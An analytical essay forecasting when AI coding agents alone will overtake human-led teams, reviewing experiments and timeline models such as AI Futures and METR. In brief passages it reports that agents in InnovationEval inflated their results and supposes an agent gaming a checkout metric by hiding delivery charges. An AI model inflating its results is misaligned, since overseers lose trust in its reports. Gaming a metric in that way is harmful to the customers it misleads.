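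A score isn't always enough, however. The agents in InnovationEval had one and still made little progress. Chance affected their scores enough to make a useless method look like an improvement, and testing a method took far longer than the two seconds of a CIFAR run. When experiments are slow and their results are noisy, an agent can try fewer ideas and can more easily mislead itself or others.

How much agents can gain also depends on how much people have already done. Although METR's agents had a precise score, they gained 1.5% at most, because they started from a program that dozens of contributors had been improving for almost two years. On CIFAR, where fewer people had searched as hard, borrowing a standard trick was enough to set a record. Further gains may be possible even on the heavily searched version of NanoGPT. According to Wang (2026), the company Recursive cut the record from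 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June, or about 3%, with what Wang calls "AI-for-AI" work, which could mean agents alone or a team.

Models did better than a leading expert at designing a good study, even though that takes judgment. Hall and Myers also mention an analysis of "experimental research taste", according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. That is hard to reconcile with the results of InnovationEval, unless the analysis measured only the choice of the next experiment and not the ability to make a whole project succeed.

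So whether a task has a score is only a useful first guess at whether agents alone can do it as well as a team. For the shop, making a slow page load faster resembles a speedrun, and nobody has tuned the page for two years, so agents alone may already do it as well as a team. Redesigning the checkout so that more customers complete their orders also has a score. But that score arrives slowly and depends on the season and on what competitors do, and an agent could improve it by hiding the delivery charge until the last page.

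### Large products

Agents don't seem to fail at a software project just because it is large. In one contest, models wrote JavaScript engines, the programs that run the code inside web pages, from scratch. The best new engine passed 97.7% of the tests that counted, 11.5 percentage points more than QuickJS-NG, an established open-source engine. A JavaScript engine is a large piece of software, but it is also unusually well specified, with a public standard and thousands of tests.

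In a later round, agents in eight runs tried to fix the winning engine's remaining failures without breaking anything that already worked. In five of the runs they broke something, and in all five they had checked only a sample of the tests before submitting. An experienced engineer would probably have insisted on running every test, though a second agent told to insist on this might have done just as well.

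QuickJS-NG is also a poor stand-in for T. Its developers were not competing in the contest, and they care about things that the tests don't measure, such as keeping the engine small. No published test seems to compare agents alone with a first-rate team that has the same agents, budget and deadline and works for months on a product that has to satisfy customers.

Cost is one reason. Ten teams of three engineers, with each engineer paid $300,000 a year, would cost $4.5 million for six months, excluding computing. And if agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would roughly triple in that time, so the results would apply to models that customers had already replaced.

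Random variation between runs also makes the gap between A and T hard to measure, especially as it shrinks. In Prime Intellect's contest, two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after a day. If teams varied as much as agents, a test would need about 15 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 50-step advantage for the teams, and about 90 for a 20-step advantage. Without very large experiments, it may therefore be impossible to tell whether the centaur phase is in its last years or already over.

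A cheaper test could start with several copies of the shop's existing software, each randomly assigned to a human-led team or to agents alone. Every group would receive the same customer complaints and requests for a month. Then the tax rules would change without warning, and independent engineers who didn't know which group had maintained each copy would measure how long each group took to update its software and how many invoices were wrong.

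## Forecasts of when agents will overtake human-led teams

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of when agents alone (A) will catch up with human-led teams (T) and end the centaur phase. Forecasters have instead predicted dates for other milestones, ranging from 2027 to 2050. Most of these milestones compare AI with people who have no AI (H), so a forecast for one of them is not a forecast of when the phase will end.

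### What the Automated Coder milestone measures

The best-known milestone for coding is the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather do its coding with AI and no engineers than with engineers and no AI. This comparison leaves out the company's actual arrangement, in which engineers use AI.

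Suppose the company's engineers could finish 10 features a month without AI, AI alone could finish 11, and the two together could finish 40. The company has reached the milestone, because it would rather have 11 features than 10. But it would be foolish to fire the engineers, since output would fall from 40 features a month to 11.

The forecasters' own figures imply an even wider gap between engineers with AI and AI alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, estimates that engineers with AI will be about 20 times as fast as engineers without it when the milestone arrives. In the group's full model, the figure is 32. If AI alone only just matches unaided engineers by then, engineers with AI will also be 20 or more times as fast as AI alone, and the centaur phase, in which people working with AI do best, will be far from over.

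However, the gap might close quickly. In the full model, coding tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a single important task that AI can't do limits how much it can produce alone. Once AI learns that task, A could rise very fast.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also describes an Automated Coder as able to replace an AI project's entire coding staff. That is a stronger condition than the choice between engineers and AI. If it were met, people working with AI agents would no longer be best at coding in the narrow sense, but people would still choose what to investigate and which experiments to run, a skill the forecasters call research taste.

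The same group has used three other milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI has to do | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | Do an AI company's coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer, with 30 agents for every human research engineer, on 5% of its computing budget | A with H, by a wide margin |
| Automated Coder | Be worth more to the company than all its software engineers would be without AI | A with H |
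| Superhuman AI Researcher | Be worth more than a team of the world's best researchers without AI | A with H, for research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task | A with H, for almost everything |

Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes closest to marking the end of the phase, although its definition also compares AI with people working alone. Directing agents, questioning a customer and reviewing a design are all cognitive tasks. An AI that does them at least as well as the best people could replace the engineer in a human-led team, and the team would lose only what the engineer knew that the AI couldn't find out.

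But this milestone also requires AI to match the best lawyers and historians, so agents could catch up in software well before then. The phase therefore probably ends between Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates how a leading company develops AI. The company uses computing power and its researchers' labour to produce better training methods. The model combines these methods with the computing power used for training into a measure called "effective compute". If the company doubles its computing power for training and gets twice as much out of each unit, its effective compute quadruples.

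The December 2025 version converts effective compute into a time horizon, using METR's measurements of the length of tasks that agents can finish alone. Each forecaster then guesses what time horizon an AI would need to automate coding completely. Suppose the best model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, and an Automated Coder must complete 80% of tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The time horizon would have to double 11 times, which would take 44 months if it doubled every four months.

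The model then adjusts this simple estimate. Growth in computing power may slow as chips, energy or money run short, which would delay the date. AI also does more and more of the coding for research, which produces better AI sooner and brings the date forward.

The model also allows each doubling to come faster than the last, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a constant doubling time can never produce. Running the program many times with different guesses for its inputs gives a range of dates.

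After the Automated Coder milestone, the model simulates improvements in AI's research taste up to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. It then simulates progress after AI research no longer needs people. Research taste is the closest thing in the model to deciding what software to build, so these later stages also matter for how long the centaur phase lasts.

The weakest point is the time horizon that full automation requires. The AI Futures Project admits that nobody knows what it is, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough, so the group added two other methods in August 2026.

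### Using uplift and revenue

One new method extrapolates uplift, the speedup that AI gives engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of one means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with uplift minus one doubling every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

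All three inputs are rough guesses. The uplift of 2 is a compromise between METR's second randomized trial, whose results were probably too low, and an Anthropic staff survey that gave an average of 4. The doubling time comes partly from comparing that survey with one seven months earlier, in which the median was 1.25. But the earlier survey covered people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, so the two may not be comparable. Uplift compares T with H, so inferring when A will pass H requires a further assumption.

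The other method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The forecasters extend this trend and guess how much revenue a company would have when it automated coding. But revenue depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power the company reserves for customers.

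Kokotajlo was surprised that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, and became somewhat more confident as a result. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the same authors chose the inputs for all three. They concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Eli Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing inputs for that method.

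### How the dates moved

The revisions began with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians (the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%) were somewhat later.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Another author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 | Jurkovic: 2028 |
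| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead: January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Halstead: likely in 2027 |

The forecasts made in December 2025 gave later dates mostly because the model had changed, not because of new evidence about AI. Its improved account of how AI speeds up research predicted a smaller speedup before coding was fully automated. Lifland then moved the model's result from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. A later post gives Lifland's December date as early 2032.

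Four months later, new evidence brought the dates forward again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple estimate above, the lower requirement would bring the date forward by about nine months and the faster doubling by another 16. The full model takes more into account, and Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier.

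Lifland made smaller changes in August than Kokotajlo, who mostly adopted the model's new result. Kokotajlo also considered how closely events were matching *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to 75%. At that rate, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

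The forecasters were still very uncertain. Kokotajlo's 10% to 90% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. One of Brendan Halstead's concerns was that AI's honesty and behavior might improve more slowly than its technical ability. If so, people who check agents' claims would stay useful for longer. Such checks would have been useful in Epoch AI's InnovationEval, where both agents inflated their results.

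In the November update, Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the chance of this speedup was less than 4%, so they kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress that much by November 2026. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

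Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In the model, an Automated Coder comes before a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the update implies an Automated Coder in 2027 or earlier.

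A result this unlikely under the model could mean that AI is progressing faster than expected, or that the measurement is wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match the result assumes that the measurement is right. METR thought Anthropic's progress might have sped up by as little as 1.3 times, in which case AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.2 times. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the report also had several plausible interpretations.

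In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Naam raises a more basic problem with forecasts based on time horizons. At 80% reliability, the time horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as those Naam calculated for real work at OpenAI. If time horizons double every four months, closing that gap would take more than two years. The gap wouldn't necessarily delay an Automated Coder, because forecasters can set the required time horizon higher to allow for test tasks being easier than real work. But if Kokotajlo set the requirement at one year because a year of real work seemed like enough, his forecast date is probably too early.

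### A simpler model and a more cautious forecast

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts the share of AI research and development that AI can do. In the model, people work only on the rest, so by Amdahl's law the same staff get through the work 100 times as fast once AI can do 99% of it. Kwa gave the model eight inputs instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, partly because changing one input to the AI Futures Model could move its forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

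The share rises with effective compute, but more and more slowly as it approaches 100%. Under Kwa's mid-range assumptions, a roughly 17-fold increase in effective compute raises the share from 50% to 73%. Further 17-fold increases raise it to 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%. At the growth rate Kwa assumed for early 2026, each increase would take a little over a year.

Kwa thought the share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and the model's median date for 99% is in 2032. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and described its inputs as educated guesses. Progress may already be faster than it predicts. If Cotra is right that AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold by October, the share at Anthropic was already 90%. Even starting from 50% in January, the share would not reach 90% until 2028 under the steps above.

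Kwa deliberately assumed that the share never reaches 100%, so in this model people always remain the bottleneck and the centaur phase never ends. The model can only estimate when people's part of the work becomes very small.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, gave a median forecast of 2033 for a Superhuman Coder, later than its co-authors expected. Schwarz explains the difference in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. Both groups started from an AI that could do clearly specified research coding tasks taking a skilled person about eight hours, and estimated how long each remaining improvement would take.

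| What still had to improve | FutureSearch | AI Futures authors |
|---|---|---|
| Making large changes to large programs | 11 months | 3 months |
| Working from a vague description, without tests | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Becoming much cheaper and faster | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Unforeseen difficulties, such as agents coordinating poorly | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |

These differences add up to more than three years. The largest difference involves vague goals and missing tests, which is also where people still seem to help agents most. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, it is hard to finish training an AI to do it in much less than six months, because someone has to produce examples or check results. Agents' poorer results on OpenAI's real tasks support the view that learning to handle vague goals and missing tests is hard, but they can't show whether it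 takes 18 months.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, published in April 2026, moved the forecast from 2032 to 2031. The earlier date came from FutureSearch's model, while the 2033 median had allowed for factors outside the model. The forecast moved mainly because several events resembled the scenario, including disputes between AI companies and the US government and the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. These events are weak evidence of how soon agents will be able to write software from a vague brief.

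### Judgments that don't use a model

Amodei is unusual in having predicted the length of the centaur phase itself, but he described it only as "very brief." If the phase lasts a few years, as Axios described it, then counting from February 2026 it would end around 2028 or 2029. Amodei's more precise estimate of one or two years was for end-to-end coding, not for the end of the phase.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg has used the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Such an AI would not have to match a professional software engineer, let alone a team. But agents may surpass engineers before they reach Minimal AGI, because coding is one of the things AI does best.

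The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives much later dates. In April and May it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The answer depends on the slowest occupation, so if agents overtook software engineers in 2029 but judges only in 2050, the correct answer would be 2050.

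Past forecasts give some reason to trust AI company leaders more than superforecasters on this subject. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

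Stretching Amodei's January estimate of six to 12 months in the same proportion would mean that AI handles most or all of software engineering by some date between July 2026 and January 2029. But Todd's test favours people who predicted rapid progress, because it covers a short period in which AI advanced unusually fast. Someone who underestimated coding agents in 2026 could still be right that AI won't take over some other profession before 2050.

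### Different questions and real disagreement

Different definitions can't explain most of the spread in forecasts between 2027 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is quite similar to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and arguably easier, because it requires AI to beat only 90th-percentile professionals instead of matching the very best. Yet AI Futures forecasters gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, about 20 years before the median dates from the Institute's panel.

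Timing explains some of the difference between the forecasts, because the panel answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The assumptions differ too. AI Futures forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically possible, so its forecasts leave out regulation or a voluntary pause, either of which could delay the milestone by years. The rest is probably real disagreement about how fast AI will improve and how much it will speed up its own development.

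Forecasts about coding alone vary less. The most recent medians for Automated Coder or Superhuman Coder range from November 2027 to 2031, and the November update implies an even earlier date. In August, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts for the same milestone were two years apart, so the choice of question doesn't explain all of this spread either.

These dates are probably too early for the end of the centaur phase, since people could keep improving agents' work after AI alone had overtaken unaided engineers. How much later the phase would end depends on the disputed question of how much AI research will speed up. In August, Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was only about a year after his median for an Automated Coder. If AI research speeds up that much, engineers may have little time to benefit from working with an Automated Coder before they can no longer improve its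 work. With a smaller speedup, they could keep improving it for much longer, as people did in chess.

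## Why the date is hard to forecast

The simplest way to forecast when agents will take over a kind of work is to guess how long a task they must be able to finish alone, then extend the trend in task length to that point. If the best agents' time horizon is N, the horizon they need is R and the doubling time is D, the wait is D × log₂(R/N), where log₂(R/N) is the number of times N has to double to reach R. All three inputs are uncertain, but R is by far the hardest to estimate.

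### The required horizon

N was about a working week, or 40 hours, in November 2026, as Faisal reports from METR's update. Starting from there, the formula gives these dates:

| Required horizon (R) | Doublings needed | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
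| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

Raising R from one month to ten years adds 6.9 doublings, which take 25 months at the faster rate and 48 months at the slower one. Today's horizon, N, affects the dates for both values of R equally, so measuring it better would not help anyone choose between those dates.

Forecasters do disagree this much about R. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland's central estimate of the horizon a Superhuman Coder would need was ten years, while Jurkovic's was six weeks. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would take almost two years to grow from Jurkovic's estimate to Lifland's. Both were also very unsure, with 80% intervals of 16 to 4,000 hours for Jurkovic and one month to 1,200 years for Lifland. Lifland's interval covers about 14 doublings, which would take about four years at that rate.

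Those guesses are for the point where AI far outperforms unaided engineers (H). Nobody seems to have published a guess for the horizon at which agents alone (A) would match a human-led team (T). There may be no such horizon, because the team improves too.

### Today's horizon

Errors in N matter less, provided N and R refer to the same kind of task. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size moves the date by only about four months at the faster rate.

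The choice of task matters much more. In March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on one class of easily checked software tasks. One of its examples was a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely alone. Yet OpenAI's figures for its employees' real tasks imply a horizon of two to three hours for models released months later.

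AI 2027 allows for the gap between tests and real work. It estimates that a Superhuman Coder would need a horizon of six months on real work but ten years on tests like METR's, which is 20 times as long. Someone who took the current horizon (N) from METR's tests and the required horizon (R) from real work would leave out 4.3 doublings and get a date about 16 months too early.

Even that correction assumes horizons grow equally fast on both kinds of task, but Naam found much slower growth on OpenAI's real work between June and October. If that continues, the formula also needs a different D, and there are too few measurements of real work to estimate one.

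### Whether the trend will hold

The doubling time has fallen repeatedly. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days.

Extending the trend has still worked fairly well over short periods. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra thought the prediction was much too conservative. November's figure of about 40 hours was at the top of the predicted range, but only three-quarters of a doubling above the central guess, or less than three months of progress. A forecast of the end of the centaur phase may have to extend the trend for several years, which leaves much more time for the trend to change.

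One reason to expect a slowdown is that AI companies may have been using up a cheap source of progress. *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that growth would slow that year or the next, once reinforcement learning (training on practice tasks) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Doing ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 9% to a company's training budget if it starts at 1% of that budget, but makes the budget five and a half times as large if it starts at half. METR's November figure did not yet show a slowdown.

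OpenAI may also have had a one-off jump. In November, METR reported a recent acceleration in how well the company's models predict text. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use computing power it had been unable to use before. gw considers this the leading explanation, but not a certain one.

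Cost could also delay the date. Udinmwen reports that top researchers were running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. By comparison, an engineer on $300,000 a year costs about $1,200 per working day. If longer tasks need much more computing, agents may become able to complete them before companies are willing to pay for the computing.

AI-assisted research could instead speed up the trend. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second step fails if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about this shortage, since extra labour has already helped a great deal. But the shortage could still appear later,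 and some better training methods may only work in larger models, which would need more computing power however many agents a company has.

The date depends on whether the doubling time changes. Suppose agents need a horizon of one working year. If their horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach it in mid-2028. If the doubling time returns to seven months after the first year, that date moves back by about eight months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, agents will reach a one-year horizon about four months before mid-2028.

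If each doubling takes less time than the last, R also matters less. Doubling times of 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 months and so on never add up to more than 36 months, so agents would reach any horizon within three years. The difference between requiring a one-month horizon and requiring a ten-year horizon would shrink from 25 months to 15. This is why a single input could move the AI Futures Model's forecast by two decades, as METR found.

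Even if training works best on tasks whose results a computer can check, METR's curve might not slow. Time horizons on checkable tasks could keep doubling at the same rate while agents remained poor at choosing what to build, and a forecast based on the curve would then give too early a date.

### From longer tasks to faster work

Nobody knows how much more useful agents become when their horizon doubles. METR explored this in March 2026 with a two-hour role-playing exercise. Three of its researchers played themselves, working on their current projects with imaginary agents that had a 200-hour horizon. The best real models at the time had a horizon of about 12 hours. Kwa, who ran the game, decided how well the agents did on tasks that are hard to check.

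The players recorded in a spreadsheet what they and their agents did each hour, and completed two simulated days. Most thought they had done one to two weeks' work, and estimated that they were three to five times as fast as with the real models.

Suppose speed grows as some power *p* of the horizon. If people became three times as fast when the horizon grew 17 times as long, then 17ᵖ = 3, and *p* is ln 3 / ln 17, or about 0.39. Each doubling of the horizon would make people 31% faster, and a tenfold speedup would require a horizon about 370 times as long. If people instead became five times as fast, *p* would be 0.57, and a tenfold speedup would require a horizon 57 times as long. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the tenfold speedup would come about ten months later in the first case than in the second.

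The evidence for either number is very weak. One comparison can't show that speed follows a power of the horizon, since many other curves would fit it. The players were guessing how much they would have achieved with agents that don't exist, and Kwa warns that they may have been too optimistic. The imaginary agents also worked twice as fast as real ones in their fast mode, so the longer horizon may not account for all of the gain.

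Other guesses give quite different powers. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, AI made research engineers at leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. The best public horizon rose from 5.3 hours to about 12 in roughly the same period, which gives a power of only 0.16. Anthropic staff put their own speedup at about four in a spring poll and, as Cotra reports, about 12 in an October poll. Public horizons grew at most two and a half times between those polls, which gives a power of at least 1.2. That is probably too high, because the October poll was about an internal model whose horizon may have been longer than any public model's.

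In the exercise, people's attention limited progress before the agents' abilities did. One player spent the second day just trying to understand what the other two players' agents had built. Kwa then sketched a future research project that would take 42 days but contain only about eight hours of agent work, so even infinitely fast agents would save almost no time. Most of the 42 days would go on experiments, people's own work and reviews, including two weeks for an AI company to check the findings before publication.

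But people would probably change the schedule. Another player, Tom Cunningham, suggested that agents could predict reviewers' comments, so researchers could improve a report before sending it to anyone. If those predictions were good, speed would grow faster with the horizon than the exercise suggested.

### Human-led teams improve too

The exercise was about people who use agents, so it is better evidence about the growth of T than of A. Even rapid growth in A won't end the centaur phase unless A grows faster than T.

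Suppose agents alone can finish five of the online shop's customer requests a month to a good standard, while a team using the same agents can finish 20. The agents' output doubles every six months. The team's output might double as well, or it might grow by only half:

| Months from now | Agents alone | Team, if its output also doubles | Team, if its output grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
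| 6 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 12 | 20 | 80 | 45 |
| 18 | 40 | 160 | 68 |
| 24 | 80 | 320 | 101 |
| 30 | 160 | 640 | 152 |

Suppose agents working alone start out finishing a quarter as many requests as a team of people working with agents, and the agents' output doubles every six months. After a year, the agents finish as many requests as the team did at the start. If the team's output has also doubled every six months, the team is still four times as productive as the agents, and will stay so while both keep doubling at that rate. Comparing the agents with last year's team would therefore give the false impression that the team no longer does better than agents alone. If the team's output instead grows by half every six months, the agents catch up after about 29 months. From then on, the team would do best to let the agents work alone, so its output would equal theirs.

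A small error in the team's estimated growth rate can shift the forecast date by years. If the team's output grew by 75% every six months instead of 50%, the agents would need 62 months to catch up instead of 29. No one has measured this rate for software teams precisely enough to distinguish 50% from 75%. METR's fixed-task pilot measured how much a newer model helped people, but not how much it improved agents working alone.

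T will probably grow more slowly once people have no attention to spare, as in the role-playing exercise. How soon that happens depends on what people contribute. A reviewer who reads every change will soon fall behind, but the shop's accountant can improve thousands of invoices by stating a tax rule once, no matter how many agents are working.

### What outsiders can't see

Better measurements would narrow these ranges, but are becoming harder to make because comparisons with H require people who will still work without AI. One developer told METR (2026) that going back to the old way was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

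Tests of A run out of difficult tasks, as METR's did with Opus 4.6. Understanding AI noted at the time that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the measurement had stopped working. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, so METR will have to keep adding longer tasks.

Outsiders also cannot use the strongest models. If a company's internal model were six months ahead of its public one, the internal model's horizon would be about three times as long at the current doubling time. A date based on public models would be right for the company's customers but six months late for its own engineers. AI companies can also spend far more on computing for their own agents than most customers can, so agents working alone might catch up with human-led teams inside an AI company while the same agents still fall short elsewhere.

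A more serious problem is that outsiders may miss a change in the trend. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration at Anthropic from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026. Outsiders can't easily work out why that guess was too low, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report.

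### Ability and adoption

Agents could overtake human-led teams well before companies act on it. In February 2026, when agents could already finish some tasks that took people a working day, Claude Code wrote only about 4% of the changes developers saved on GitHub, according to METR.

Companies have good reasons to wait before letting agents work alone. Suppose that in March 2028 agents alone become as good as a software company's team of people and agents. The company might run a three-month trial, count the faults that customers find over the next six months, and then spend three months changing contracts and responsibilities. It would let the agents work alone from March 2029. A forecaster who used the end of human review to date when agents caught up would be a year late.

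A company may also stop reviewing while people are still making its software better, if it loses more from waiting for reviews than from occasional mistakes. Kwa expects some organisations to be under enormous competitive pressure to streamline their reviews. Changes in hiring or review are therefore poor evidence of when A catches up with T, unless the company also records what happens to quality.

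### What would change the estimate

Over the next year, the most informative result would come from a randomized trial comparing agents alone with human-led teams on long software projects. If human guidance no longer improved the newest agents' work, the phase would be very close to ending, or already over, for that kind of project. If guidance still helped a lot, and as much as it did with the previous generation of models, the phase would last longer than most forecasts of coding automation suggest.

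Without such a trial, the best guide is probably how often agents succeed at real work at AI companies. If the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks doubles every 3.6 months, agents' success rate on those that take two to four hours should rise from 46% to about 85% by late 2027. If it doubles every seven months, the success rate would reach about 70%. A rate near 85% should move the estimated end of the phase earlier, and one well below 70% should move it later. Progress on complex coding, where OpenAI's agents did badly, would matter especially.

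The Remote Labor Index offers another check by testing AI on whole freelance projects, including web applications, architecture and video. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. If the odds of success keep growing at that rate, AI will complete half of the projects by early 2027. Reaching that level on time would suggest an earlier end to the period when people working with AI agents do software engineering best, and staying below 30% throughout 2027 would suggest a later one. Results on web applications matter more here than the overall score, which could also rise because AI got better at video editing.

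METR's tests of judgment could also change the estimate. If METR's staff start using AI-designed evaluations in their own research without rewriting them, agents will have become much better at deciding what to build, and the phase will probably end sooner. If agents go another year without producing a useful design, that would be a reason to expect a longer phase, even if they get far better at building what someone else has designed.

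The time horizon should have a smaller influence because it measures only A. The best horizon in November 2027 would be about 400 hours at the current doubling time, or about 130 hours at seven months per doubling. The higher figure would support an earlier end only if human-led teams had not gained as much from the same models.

Company records could help show how much people still add to agents' work. If reviewers changed less and less of that work and customers found no more faults than before, people would probably be adding less, which would suggest that the period when people working with agents do best will end sooner. If faults rose whenever companies cut back on review, people would still be catching mistakes that agents miss, and the period would probably last longer.
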